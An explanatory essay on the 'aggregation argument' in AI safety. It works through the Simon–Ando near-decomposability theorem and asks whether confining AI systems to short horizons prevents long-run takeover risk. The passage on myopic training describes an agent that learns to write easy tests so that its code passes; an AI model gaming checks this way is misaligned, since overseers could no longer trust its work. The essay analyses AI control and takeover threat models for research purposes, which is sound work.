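# How many short-horizon agents can shift the long run: the aggregation argument and the limits of confining AI by time horizon

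## Blocks, aggregates and planning horizons

The aggregation argument in AI safety holds that many agents can together change the long-run course of a system, even when each agent plans only a little way ahead and acts only in its own small part of the system. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. The argument matters because some researchers expect AI systems that consider only the near future to be safer. They reason that an AI system without long-run aims cannot carry out a long-run plan against people.

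The mathematics behind the aggregation argument is much older than that debate. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) studied systems whose parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them, and showed how to separate such a system's short-run behavior from its long-run behavior. Their theorem does not mention agents or planning, which the aggregation argument adds.

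### The insulated building

Ando and Simon's own example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Inside, thick walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide the building into rooms, and thin partitions that hardly insulate divide each room into cubicles. Each cubicle has a thermometer. Suppose there are three rooms, two with three cubicles and one with two, so there are eight thermometers. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles and between rooms.

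Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, though one room may still be much warmer than the next. From then on, one reading per room is enough to follow the building's temperature, so five of the eight thermometers are unnecessary. Several days later, the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

This building illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *variable* is a quantity that can change, here the temperature of one cubicle. *Coupling* is the influence of one variable on another, here the heat that flows between two cubicles for each degree of temperature difference. It is large across a partition, small across a room wall, and zero where two cubicles share no wall. A *block* is a group of variables that influence one another strongly and the rest of the system weakly, so each room is a block. The *coupling strength*, usually written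 as the Greek letter epsilon, is the upper bound on the coupling between variables in different blocks. If epsilon were zero, the rooms would never exchange heat and the building would be three separate systems. The building is a *nearly decomposable system* when epsilon is small but above zero.

An *aggregate* is a weighted sum or average of a block's variables that stands for the whole block in the long run. For a room with equal cubicles, it is the mean temperature; a cubicle twice as large would count twice. A *time scale* is roughly how long a process takes to run most of its course, which here means hours within rooms and days between them. Because these time scales differ so much, Ando and Simon could describe the system as a set of independent blocks plus a second, smaller system with one variable for each block. One can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a room's temperatures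 over the next few hours, while a prediction for the next few days needs only each room's aggregate.

The rooms do influence one another over those days, but only through their aggregates. A room's effect on its neighbour depends on how much heat it holds, and hardly at all on which cubicle the heat started in. Suppose the eight cubicles are equal and someone in a three-cubicle room, wanting a warm hour at a desk, runs a heater just long enough to warm one cubicle by 8 degrees. A few hours later, all three cubicles in that room are about 2.7 degrees warmer than they would have been. After some days, all eight are 1 degree warmer, and they stay that way because no heat leaves the building.

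Outside physics the blocks are less obvious. In a company, departments are natural candidates, since people usually deal more with others in their own department than with people elsewhere. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, redraws the building as a network. Strong links join cubicles into rooms, and each room is then treated as a single point with weak links to the other rooms. For real networks, Yang leaves the line between strong and weak links to knowledge of the field and the accuracy the problem demands, so what counts as a block depends partly on how much error is acceptable.

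### Planning by outcomes, and how far ahead

*Consequentialist planning* means predicting the outcome of each available action and choosing the action whose predicted outcome ranks highest. The term comes from ethics, but here it carries no moral claim. A chess program plans this way, while a thermostat that switches on below 19 degrees just follows a fixed rule. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give the example of AlphaZero, a program whose training rewarded it for winning the game. It can therefore make a move that looks bad at the time, such as giving up its queen, in order to win.

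The person with the heater also planned by outcomes, but only over an hour. A planner's horizon is how far ahead such planning reaches. The AI literature can mislead readers here because it uses "horizon" for at least three different things.

One of them is **task length**, the length of task that a system can complete. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the tasks and fits a curve for the system's chance of success against the human time. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A system with a two-hour horizon should succeed about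 half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though it usually needs far less time than that to complete them.

The figure therefore measures difficulty. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour a system can replace at that success rate, and rejects the common reading that it is how long an AI can work on its own. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

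*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press account of METR's November 2026 update, according to which recent models can finish tasks of about one human work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. But we could not tell from even an exact figure how far ahead a system looks on a given job. An operator can use a system capable of week-long tasks to answer a million separate customer questions, and the system need not consider anything beyond the end of each conversation.

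**Lookahead** is the number of steps over which a system works out what its actions would lead to. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that a planner with a short lookahead can choose wrongly every time it faces a certain kind of fork. The planner looks k steps ahead, and at each fork it must pick between a good action and a decoy. Neither brings any reward for the first k steps. On step k + 1, the good action brings the maximum reward and the decoy brings none. The planner can compare the two only by a step-by-step score, which is higher for the decoy. An episode of H steps has ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ such forks (the brackets mean "rounded down"), so with 100 steps and a lookahead of 4, the planner gets all 19 forks wrong. Because the environment was built for the proof, the result shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

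The remaining sense is the **outcome period**, the stretch of time over which outcomes count for the system. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) examines an agent that has a budget that can run out and optimises over a shorter period than the person it works for cares about. In one worked case, the agent picks a risky action when the period is 100 steps but not when it is 200, so the length of the period changes what the agent does now even when its options are the same.

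Developers can also set an outcome period in training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "myopic" training, in which developers never adjust a system based on outcomes beyond a limited time. In its example, an agent writes tests for a piece of software and then writes the software. If the reward for passing the tests also reinforces how the agent wrote them, the agent can learn to write easy tests. Developers can prevent this by putting the two stages in separate training periods. In *MONA* (2025), a paper on one such method, developers can trade safety against performance by changing the length of the period.

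A system's lookahead can differ in length from its outcome period. A chess program may search only ten moves deep and still choose moves by how the game is likely to end, because it scores the positions at the edge of its search by the chance of winning from there. Conversely, a system may predict next year's prices quite well and use the prediction only to raise today's sales.

The aggregation argument is about lookahead and the outcome period, not directly about task length. Here, *horizon* on its own means how far ahead an agent's choices take outcomes into account, by whatever route. A *short-horizon agent* chooses actions for their effects inside its own block, over a period much shorter than the aggregates need to change. In the building, this is anyone who thinks only about the next hour in one cubicle.

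### The confinement claim and the argument against it

The aggregation argument challenges the *confinement claim*, which holds that AI systems with short horizons cannot pursue long-run outcomes and therefore pose none of the dangers that come from pursuing them.

Barak and Edelman defend a version of the argument that AI with only short-term goals avoids one kind of danger. They contrast engineers and artists, whose products others can judge on their own merits, with heads of companies and countries, whose strategies nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out. They grant that AI built for the engineer's sort of work may carry many risks, but argue that "such machines cannot by design have any long-term goals" and so cannot have the goal of taking over the world. They also expect most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, but their reasons for that are separate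 from this argument.

The aggregation argument has four premises:

1. The domains in which agents act are nearly decomposable.
2. Actions that agents choose for short-run ends inside a block change that block's aggregate.
3. The changes that many agents make add up.
4. These changes outlast every agent's horizon.

These imply that the population of agents shifts the long run. To *shift* an aggregate means to change it predictably, whether or not anything responds to the result.

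Each premise can fail. The first is a claim about markets, institutions and computer networks, and no theorem can establish it. *Complex systems*, an essay on Simon's ideas, uses the example of a city to argue that social systems are probably less decomposable than Simon thought, because many of a city's processes were not designed by anyone and they often affect one another strongly.

The heater satisfies the second premise because all the heat it gives off counts towards the room's mean temperature. But an action can have a large effect inside a block without changing the aggregate. A fan that only blows warm air from one cubicle into the next fails the premise because, although it may warm the second cubicle noticeably, it leaves the room's mean unchanged, and its effect disappears within hours.

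Whether the agents' effects add up also depends on their direction. If all eight occupants run their heaters as the first one did, the building ends up 8 degrees warmer, but if four heat and four cool by equal amounts, it ends up at its original temperature. Summing leaves the *common bias*, the part of the agents' effects on an aggregate that points the same way for all of them. The agents need no contact with one another for this. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could split the work up and do it in parallel. That seems right for measuring ability, but the aggregation argument is about exactly this sort of divisible work, since a thousand separate jobs can all push on the same aggregate.

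The building satisfies the fourth premise by construction, because its outer walls let no heat out. Many real aggregates, however, drift back after a disturbance. The *restoring rate*, r, is the share of an aggregate's displacement that the system undoes in each time step. If leaks in the outer walls undid a tenth of the extra warmth each day, nearly half would remain after a week, well beyond a one-hour planning horizon. At a high enough restoring rate, the extra warmth would be gone within hours.

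The four premises, if true, establish that the long run changes, but not that limits on horizon fail to confine AI consequentialism. Consequentialism requires that something choose actions because of the outcomes it predicts, and no agent in the argument chooses anything for its long-run effect. If the extra warmth slowly ruined the wiring in the walls, the occupants would keep running their heaters for the same reason as before, an hour's comfort.

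Short-sighted systems sometimes do well in the long run without choosing the long-run result. *MONA* allows that a myopic agent can reach better long-term results "by being lucky", when the action that looks best now also happens to be best later. A population with a common bias does not depend on luck in that way, since an observer who knew the bias could forecast the result, but the population still would not have chosen it.

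The extra step would be to show that the agents *steer* the aggregate, or that something acting through them does. A process steers an aggregate if it changes the aggregate and would act differently if its effect on the aggregate were different. A landlord who monitored the building's temperature and handed out or removed heaters in response would be steering it, even if every occupant thought only about the next hour.

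## What the Simon–Ando theorem proves

The Simon–Ando theorem of 1961 describes the behaviour of the insulated building exactly, including when one can treat the blocks as separate and when one aggregate per block is enough. Ando and Simon had economics in mind, where it justifies ignoring weak links when studying one part of an economy. *Stochastic Data Clustering* (Meyer and Wessell, 2010) illustrates the typical case with three small countries whose companies trade heavily at home and only a little across borders.

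### The system as a matrix

The theorem covers systems in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of all the current values. Write the current values as a list, x(t), and put the weights into a square table P, a *matrix*, with one row for each variable. One time step is then

x(t+1) = P x(t)

A smaller building than the earlier one is enough to show how this works. It has two rooms, A and B, with two equal cubicles each. Cubicle A1 faces B1 through the wall, and A2 faces B2. Inside a room the exchange rate is 0.4, which means that in each step a cubicle moves 0.4 of a degree towards its room-mate for every degree of difference between them. Between facing cubicles the rate is 0.001. That leaves a weight of 0.599 on the cubicle's own temperature, and P looks like this:

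| Next temperature of | Weight on A1 | Weight on A2 | Weight on B1 | Weight on B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.599 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.001 |
| B1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.599 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.599 |

The large weights form two squares along the diagonal, one for each room, and the weights outside the squares are tiny. Shpak, Stadler and colleagues write such a matrix as P\* + εC in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, which applies the theorem to evolution (they use the letter A where this section has P). P\* is block-diagonal, meaning it has zeros everywhere outside the squares. It describes the same building with a perfectly insulating wall. C holds the pattern of the links between blocks, and the coupling strength ε scales them all down, here to 0.001.

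There is no agreed value of ε below which a system becomes nearly decomposable. In *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, Dayar and Stewart add up the weights outside the block in each row and call the largest total the degree of coupling, which they describe as generally less than 0.1. Meyer and Wessell divide the total weight outside the blocks by the total weight in the matrix, and treat the result as meaningful only when compared with the results for other matrices or other ways of drawing the blocks. Both measures equal 0.001 for the two rooms.

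### Eigenvalues as rates of decay

P changes the shape of most temperature patterns, but it multiplies a few of them by a single number, which leaves their shape the same. Each of these patterns is an *eigenvector* of P, and the number is its *eigenvalue*. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 lasts forever, one with eigenvalue 0.5 halves at each step, and one with an eigenvalue near 0 disappears almost at once.

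The two-room building has four of these patterns:

- All four cubicles are equally warm. The eigenvalue is 1.
- Room A is warm and room B equally cool. The eigenvalue is 0.998.
- A1 and B1 are warm, A2 and B2 equally cool. The eigenvalue is 0.2.
- A1 and B2 are warm, A2 and B1 equally cool. The eigenvalue is 0.198.

These are easy to check by hand. If both cubicles of room A start at +1 degree and both cubicles of room B at −1, no heat flows inside either room, because the two cubicles in each room have the same temperature. The difference across the wall is 2 degrees, so each cubicle in A loses 0.001 × 2 and ends the step at 0.998. If instead A1 and B1 start at +1 and A2 and B2 at −1, no heat flows through the wall, and A1 loses 0.4 × 2 to A2 and ends the step at 0.2.

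Any starting temperatures are a sum of these four patterns, and each pattern shrinks at its own rate whatever the others do. Suppose A1 starts at 40 degrees, A2 at 20, and both cubicles of B at 10. Then the temperature of A1 after t steps is

20 + 10 × 0.998^t + 5 × 0.2^t + 5 × 0.198^t

and the other cubicles have the same four terms with different signs. The 20 is the average of the whole building, which never changes. The term with 0.998 carries the difference between the rooms. The remaining two carry the differences inside the rooms, and they are practically gone after a handful of steps.

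With a perfectly insulating wall, the eigenvalues would be 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2. The 1 appears twice because each room would keep its own average for ever. The weak links change this pair to 1 and 0.998 and hardly move the other two. Ando and Simon proved that, in general, the eigenvalues and patterns of the coupled system approach those of the separate blocks as ε goes to zero. In a system that conserves its total, as this one does, each block therefore contributes one slow pattern with an eigenvalue at or just below 1, and all the fast patterns are differences within blocks.

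### The four phases

The table follows the building from its uneven start to a common temperature.

| Step | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 1 | 31.97 | 27.99 | 10.03 | 10.01 | 19.96 |
| 2 | 30.36 | 29.56 | 10.04 | 10.04 | 19.92 |
| 5 | 29.90 | 29.90 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 19.80 |
| 100 | 28.19 | 28.19 | 11.81 | 11.81 | 16.37 |
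| 346 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 10.00 |
| 1,000 | 21.35 | 21.35 | 18.65 | 18.65 | 2.70 |
| 3,000 | 20.02 | 20.02 | 19.98 | 19.98 | 0.05 |

After five steps, the cubicles in room A differ by about 0.006 degrees, while the gap between the room averages has fallen only from 20 to 19.8 degrees. That gap takes about 346 steps to halve, whereas the difference inside a room shrinks to about a fifth of its size in a single step.

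The boundaries between the phases depend on how much error one accepts, which here is half a degree. In the first phase, which lasts three steps, the cubicles in each room are still evening out and each room behaves as if it were alone. From step 3 to step 25, the rooms have settled internally and one can still ignore the heat passing through the wall between them. A forecast that treats room A as isolated puts it at 30 degrees, and the true figure at step 25 is 29.5. After step 25, the error exceeds half a degree. Room A cools and room B warms, but the cubicles inside each room stay level with each other, so one temperature per room is enough to describe the whole building. This third phase lasts until about step 1,840, when the rooms are within half a degree of each other and the building has settled.

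Shpak and colleagues point out that the two kinds of simplification are valid over different periods. In the first phase, one can split the system into blocks but cannot yet replace a block by its aggregate. In the second phase, the blocks have settled and the links between them are still negligible, so both simplifications work. In the third phase, the links matter, so only the aggregates work.

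*Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (Hartfiel, 1996) describes the same course through the powers of P, which give the effect of many steps at once. The rows inside each diagonal block first become identical, and much later the blocks above and below them turn into multiples of the same rows. In the two-room building, the fifth power of P has entries of about 0.498 and 0.497 within a room. So after five steps, the temperatures of A1 and A2 are each almost exactly half A1's starting temperature plus half A2's, with a weight of about 0.0025 on the starting temperature of each cubicle in the other room.

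The order of the quantifiers in the theorem is easy to lose in an example. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, start from the accuracy demanded. For any accuracy short of perfection, and any given set of separate blocks, there is a coupling above zero and a time T with these properties:

- Up to time T, treating the blocks as separate gives every variable to within the accuracy demanded.
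- At all times, a smaller matrix with one row for each block gives the aggregates to within that accuracy.
- After time T, multiplying each aggregate by fixed internal shares recovers the individual variables to within that accuracy.

Their proof can be sketched briefly for two blocks, in the version where x(t) holds probabilities. The argument starts at a time T by which each block has nearly settled internally but has lost very little probability to the other. From then on, the contents of each block are close to a multiple of its internal equilibrium, so two numbers nearly determine the whole state. The small discrepancies at time T do not grow afterwards, because P never increases the distance between two probability distributions.

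The aggregation argument relies on the long third phase, in which blocks affect one another almost entirely through their aggregates. But this phase also ends. In the two-room building, after about 3,000 steps, it no longer matters which room started warm, and only the building's total heat still depends on the starting temperatures.

### How to build the smaller matrix

The smaller matrix has one entry for each pair of blocks, giving the influence of one aggregate on another. To calculate these entries, Shpak and colleagues first treat each block as isolated and find its internal equilibrium, meaning the shares in which its contents settle among its variables. They then average the links leading out of the block, weighting each variable's links by that variable's share.

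In the two-room building this takes one line. The shares are a half and a half, every cubicle has a link of 0.001 to the other room, and the average is 0.001. So the smaller matrix for the room averages is:

| Next average of | Weight on room A | Weight on room B |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Room B | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.998, exactly the two slow ones of the full matrix.

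The weighting matters more when a block does not settle evenly, as in an 8 × 8 matrix from Courtois's work that Dayar and Stewart reproduce. The matrix describes a *Markov chain*, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities, so x(t) now holds the probability of being in each state. The chain has three blocks, with three, two and three states, and a degree of coupling of 0.001. The middle block consists of states 4 and 5. In each step the chain moves from 4 to 5 with a probability of about 0.3 and from 5 to 4 with a probability of about 0.4, so if it could not leave the block, it would spend about 57 per cent of its time in state 4 and 43 per cent in state 5. The probability of moving to the first block is 0.0004 per step from state 4 and 0.0009 from state 5. Weighted by time spent in each state, the probability of moving from the middle block to the first is 0.57 × 0.0004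 + 0.43 × 0.0009, or about 0.00061 per step. A plain average would have given 0.00065.

In the two-room building, the smaller matrix reproduces the room averages exactly at every step, because every cubicle has the same total link to the other room. Dayar and Stewart call a system with this property *lumpable* and expect only a small percentage of the Markov chains that arise in practice to have it. Rogers (1976), in *Aggregation and Decomposition in Population Projection*, likewise calls the conditions for perfect aggregation "very severe" and says they are almost never met in practice. The theorem is useful because it does not require these conditions.

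The smaller matrix is usually only approximate, as it is when the leak is all in one spot. If A1 and B1 exchange heat at a rate of 0.002 and A2 and B2 exchange none, the recipe yields the same smaller matrix as before, since half of 0.002 is 0.001. But if the 40 degrees start in A1 and the 20 in A2, a little extra heat escapes before the room evens out, because only A1 is next to the leak. The gap between the rooms is then about 0.05 degrees smaller than if the 40 had started in A2. The smaller matrix gives the same gap for both starts, halfway between the two actual values.

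So the long run does depend on where in the room the heat began, but only by a quarter of one per cent of the gap. An agent who rearranges the inside of a block without changing its aggregate has roughly this much influence on the rest of the system, and the coupling limits that influence. The forecast of how fast the gap closes is even more accurate: the gap's half-life is about 347 steps, and the prediction was 346.

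### What the error depends on

Whether a coupling of 0.001 is small depends on the exchange rates inside the rooms. Suppose the rate inside both rooms were 0.004 instead of 0.4, with the same wall between them. The eigenvalues would be 1, 0.998, 0.992 and 0.990. When the temperature gap between the rooms had halved, the cubicles of room A would still differ by almost a degree, so there would be no long period in which the rooms had settled and the building had not.

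Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, analysed this dependence for systems whose weights are probabilities. He expressed the accuracy of the Simon–Ando approximation as a function of the maximum coupling ε and two properties of the blocks. A block's *conditioning* is roughly how much a small change in its weights alters its equilibrium and its other patterns. Its *indecomposability* is how far it is from splitting into weakly linked pieces. The rooms with an internal rate of 0.004 have low indecomposability because each is close to being two separate cubicles.

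Yu and colleagues give an example of how badly the approximation can fail. It has two blocks of two states each, and only one state in each block has an exit to the other block. A chain that starts in the first block's exit state and one that starts in that block's other state have the same aggregate, because both are certain to be in the first block. But if movement within the blocks is much slower than movement between them, then at times on the order of one divided by the exit probability, the chain that began at the exit is mostly in the second block while the other is still in the first. To reach an accuracy of 0.1, the exit probability must be as low as the order of the slower block's internal rate. A single slow block is enough to make the approximation inaccurate for the whole system, however quickly the other blocks settle.

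The sources differ on how fast the error shrinks as the coupling weakens. According to the abstract of *Near complete decomposability*, a 1997 article on bounding the error, Courtois's aggregation method has an error of order ε, so halving the coupling halves the error. *Reduction of Markov Chains using a Value-of-Information-Based Approach* (2019) gives an error on the order of the perturbation squared, so halving the coupling would quarter it. Courtois's paper includes a procedure for getting estimates in ε² from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the blocks, which suggests that the higher accuracy takes extra work.

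Both orders can occur in one system. In the building with a single leak, doubling the leak doubles the error in the gap and roughly quadruples the error in its rate of decay. Order ε is the safer assumption when asking where an aggregate ends up after a disturbance. Near decomposability does not automatically help with other aggregation methods. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) studies a method that builds the smaller matrix with the Arnoldi iteration, a standard numerical procedure, and proves that the method's error can reach its general upper limit even for nearly decomposable chains.

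### When influence runs mostly one way

So far, the links between sets of variables have been weak in both directions. In many systems, they are strong in one direction and weak in the other. A small country's economy, for example, depends heavily on a large neighbour's but has little effect on it. Ando and Fisher proved a second theorem for such cases, with substantially the same results. In particular, variables within a set come to move in proportion long before the whole system settles, so an index for each set can stand in for its members. *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* (Fisher and Ando, 1962) explains both theorems to political scientists.

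Fisher and Ando call the lopsided systems "nearly decomposable" and those with weak links both ways "nearly completely decomposable". In this report, "nearly decomposable" still means having weak links both ways.

One of their examples is a collection of arms races. Each country's stock of weapons depends on its own and its rivals' past stocks, as in L. F. Richardson's arms-race models. The races are numbered, and countries in a higher-numbered race may also respond to stocks in a lower-numbered one. Only one country in a race needs to respond in this way, and only to one other race. For example, two regional rivals might watch the arsenals of two great powers, while the great powers pay almost no attention to the region. An analyst can then study the great powers' race by itself, and the regional race with the great powers' stocks taken as given.

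The other example is voting. From one election to the next, fixed proportions of each party's voters stay or move to other parties, with non-voters counted as a party. Suppose two minor parties, C and D, each lose 10 per cent of their voters to the major parties at every election, while only 0.1 per cent of major-party voters move to the minor parties. C also loses 30 per cent of its voters to D, and D loses 20 per cent of its voters to C. If C and D start with equal votes, C has about 41 per cent of their joint vote after three elections and is approaching 40 per cent, while that joint vote shrinks by about a tenth at each election.

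The proportion follows from what happens between C and D, regardless of which major party the defectors choose. Fisher and Ando admit that this may sound more paradoxical than it is, because a minor party that loses more voters to the major ones also retains fewer, and the analysis of the minor parties alone already includes that. In the example the proportion holds for many elections, until the minor parties together have shrunk towards 1 per cent of the electorate. The few voters who arrive from the major parties then make up a large part of the minor parties' support, and it starts to matter which minor party they join.

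This extension helps the aggregation argument by making its first premise, that agents act in nearly decomposable domains, easier to satisfy. Under Ando and Fisher's theorem, not every link between blocks has to be weak. A block can strongly affect the rest of the system as long as little of that effect feeds back to it.

### Conditions and limits

Whether links are "sufficiently weak" depends on how accurate the approximation has to be. Fisher and Ando say explicitly that a closer approximation requires weaker links, and that the theorem guarantees only that some strength above zero will be weak enough. In the two-room building, with an error of half a degree allowed, there were more than twenty steps in which the rooms had settled and one could still ignore the exchange through the wall. With a tenth of a degree allowed, only steps 4 and 5 qualify. With a hundredth of a degree, no step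 does, because the rooms need five steps to settle that closely and the isolated forecast is already off by 0.02 after one. Reducing the wall's exchange rate to 0.00005 would bring the period back.

Measuring ε alone is therefore not enough to show that the theorem applies to a real system. Yu and colleagues stress that the permitted coupling may depend on every weight inside every block, so applying the theorem as it stands requires full knowledge of the dynamics, which nobody has for an economy or a large computer network. Their version replaces the global condition with one that can be checked block by block, but it requires finding a single time at which every block has both settled and kept most of its contents.

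The system must also be linear, which rules out thresholds, saturation and any response that is more than proportional to its cause. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) obtained similar results for one class of nonlinear systems. The system must also be closed, because the equation x(t+1) = P x(t) has no term for outside actions, such as someone switching on a heater at step 50. The effect of repeated outside actions needs a separate calculation. Finally, P must stay the same. If the wall deteriorates, or companies in two of Meyer and Wessell's countries start trading heavily with each other, the old eigenvalues no longer apply.

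The theorem contains no agents, so goals can affect its forecasts only through the weights in P. In the arms-race example, the weights are meant to represent governments' strategic choices, but each is a fixed number of new weapons for each weapon a rival had last year. A government that follows this rule out of habit has the same row in P as one that has worked out that the rule serves its aims for the next fifty years, so the theorem gives the same forecast for both. The two governments would behave differently only if the rule stopped serving those aims. The far-sighted government would then change the rule, which would change the matrix used to make the forecast.

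## Whether real domains are nearly decomposable

Simon, who had co-published the theorem a year earlier, argues in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that organisations and economies have the structure it needs. He concedes that near decomposability is a strong property and that vanishingly few conceivable systems have it. But he thinks nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer.

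### Simon's case

Formal organisations are Simon's clearest social example. Each member has one immediate boss and a few subordinates. People also talk outside these lines, but mostly to a small number of colleagues, so department boundaries work much like the room walls in the insulated building. Simon attributes this to the limits of human attention. A person can hold only one conversation at a time, and most roles take time, so nobody can be a friend to thousands of people.

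Simon argues that the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and a few overall figures, such as the average price level. The price of flour should depend heavily on wheat and hardly at all on copper. His evidence is the input-output table, which records how much each industry sells to every other. He makes an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of the economy. He says this requires only a slight change to the idea of decomposability, but the exception seems large, since people who earn wages in one industry spend them on the products of many others.

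Simon also gives a general reason to expect blocks, using a story about two watchmakers. Each builds watches of 1,000 parts and must put down unfinished work whenever the phone rings. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and loses only the one in his hands. Simon estimates that if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Complex systems that grow out of stable parts are therefore the ones that have had time to form. This explains why a system has parts, but not why the links between them should stay weak. For example, a company that grew out of separate departments can later link them by running them all on one computer system.

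Simon adds that people generally believe executives plan further ahead the higher they are in an organisation. He offers no data for this, but it fits the theorem. A shift supervisor deals with today's orders, which change quickly, and a division head deals with yearly totals, which change slowly. If the belief is right, the people who attend to an organisation's aggregates also have horizons long enough to see them change. Using short-horizon AI systems only in the lower ranks would leave those people in place. If such systems also replaced the division heads, the organisation might have nobody left whose job was to notice a slow change in the totals.

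### Industries are not rooms

The input-output table is weaker evidence than it looks, because it groups firms into industries. In *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks*, Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2023) used records of 1,104,141 supplier links among 243,399 Hungarian firms to simulate disruptions of the same size on the firm network and on the industry network. They found that using the industry network led to errors of up to 37 per cent in the estimated economic losses.

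Their small example shows how this happens. An industry contains two firms, one selling only to industry 1 and the other only to industry 5. If the first firm's supplier fails, industry 1 loses 25 per cent of its production and industry 5 loses nothing. If a supplier of the second firm fails, industry 5 loses 33 per cent and industry 1 loses nothing. The industry-level model cannot distinguish the two cases, and in both it predicts a loss of 12.5 per cent for industry 1 and 16.7 per cent for industry 5. Real firms in the same industry also differ a lot. Among Hungarian makers of computers and electronics with more than 35 suppliers, two firms on average bought only about a third of their inputs from the same industries.

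This means we cannot identify an economy's blocks from a table of industries, but it does not refute Simon. Statisticians group firms by what they make, and two bakeries may never trade with each other, so an industry is often not a block. The simulation also follows shocks while they are still spreading, whereas the theorem allows aggregates to represent blocks only after the blocks have settled.

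Yang accepts Simon's theory but notes that the matrices of real complex systems often do not show neat squares along the diagonal, and therefore groups variables by the strength of their links. Yang measures the link between a group and an outside variable by the strongest single link, so a thousand weak links count no more than one. This calls for caution, because the accuracy of the theorem's approximation depends on the combined effect of the weak links, which can be as large as the effect of one strong link.

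### Finding one block at a time

Yu and colleagues see little reason why a large and varied network should divide exactly into blocks that all settle on comparable time scales. Their block-by-block check gives each candidate block a score, its *severability*. It imagines a walker who moves between variables at random, with the probabilities in P, and combines two numbers:

- *Retention* is the chance that a walker who starts somewhere in the candidate block has not left it after t steps.
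- *Mixing* measures how little the position of a walker who has stayed inside depends on where it started. It equals 1 when the starting point no longer matters.

Severability is the average of the two. In the two-room building from the previous section, room A scores highest after four steps, at 0.998. A badly chosen pair, such as A1 and B1 on opposite sides of the wall, scores only 0.32 at that step. The walker has usually left the pair by then, and if it hasn't, it is almost certainly still in the cubicle where it started.

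To find a block, the method starts with one variable, adds others that raise the score, and occasionally swaps a variable at the edge. It needs only the links out of the candidate block's variables, so an analyst could test one department or one market without mapping the whole economy. If the score at step T is close to 1, the block barely affects its surroundings until then, and afterwards a single aggregate can represent it. The error in both approximations is at most proportional to 1 minus the score.

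Yu and colleagues tried this on a standard test model of a power network, which consists of three copies of a smaller network with a few links between them. The method identified all three copies. When they replaced one copy with a single variable, a simulation of the full nonlinear model hardly changed, whereas replacing an arbitrary part of the network in the same way produced large errors. The test was favourable because the model's designers had built these blocks in. The method also relies on a linear approximation that holds near the network's synchronised state, and Yu and colleagues leave strongly nonlinear systems for later work.

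Severability also allows blocks to overlap, which the original theorem does not. In a network of word associations, "nature" belonged to five blocks. People probably belong to several blocks too, since the same person may be part of a company, a family and a profession. An action by such a person can change several aggregates, and it is then unclear which block to compare the person's horizon with.

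### When a small change grows

In a nonlinear system, a small effect can cross a weak link and then grow, unlike the small amounts of heat that cross a thick wall in the insulated building. An essay on the Understanding Society blog, *Simon on complexity*, suggests that the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 worked this way. A broken phone chain or one leader's defection might have decided whether a city rose up. The essay offers this as plausible speculation and does not test it. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, finds the assumption of near decomposability "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict.

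Nonlinearity does not always ruin the structure. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, work out when a nonlinear system still behaves as a stable sum of its parts. Their main requirement is *contraction*, which means that two copies of a system with different starting points approach each other exponentially fast. Each block must contract, and so must the slow system that describes the aggregates. The disturbances that the links cause may grow no more than proportionally with the variables behind them. Finally, the coupling must be weak enough. In the simplest case, the condition is

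ε × (a + b × c / s) / f < 1

Here the blocks contract at rate f and the slow system at rate s. The other letters measure disturbances that pass through the links. The strength of the disturbance is a when unsettled differences inside blocks disturb the blocks, b when the aggregates disturb the blocks, and c when the unsettled differences disturb the aggregates. Faster blocks therefore tolerate stronger links. If the condition holds, the true system ends up within order ε of the simplified one.

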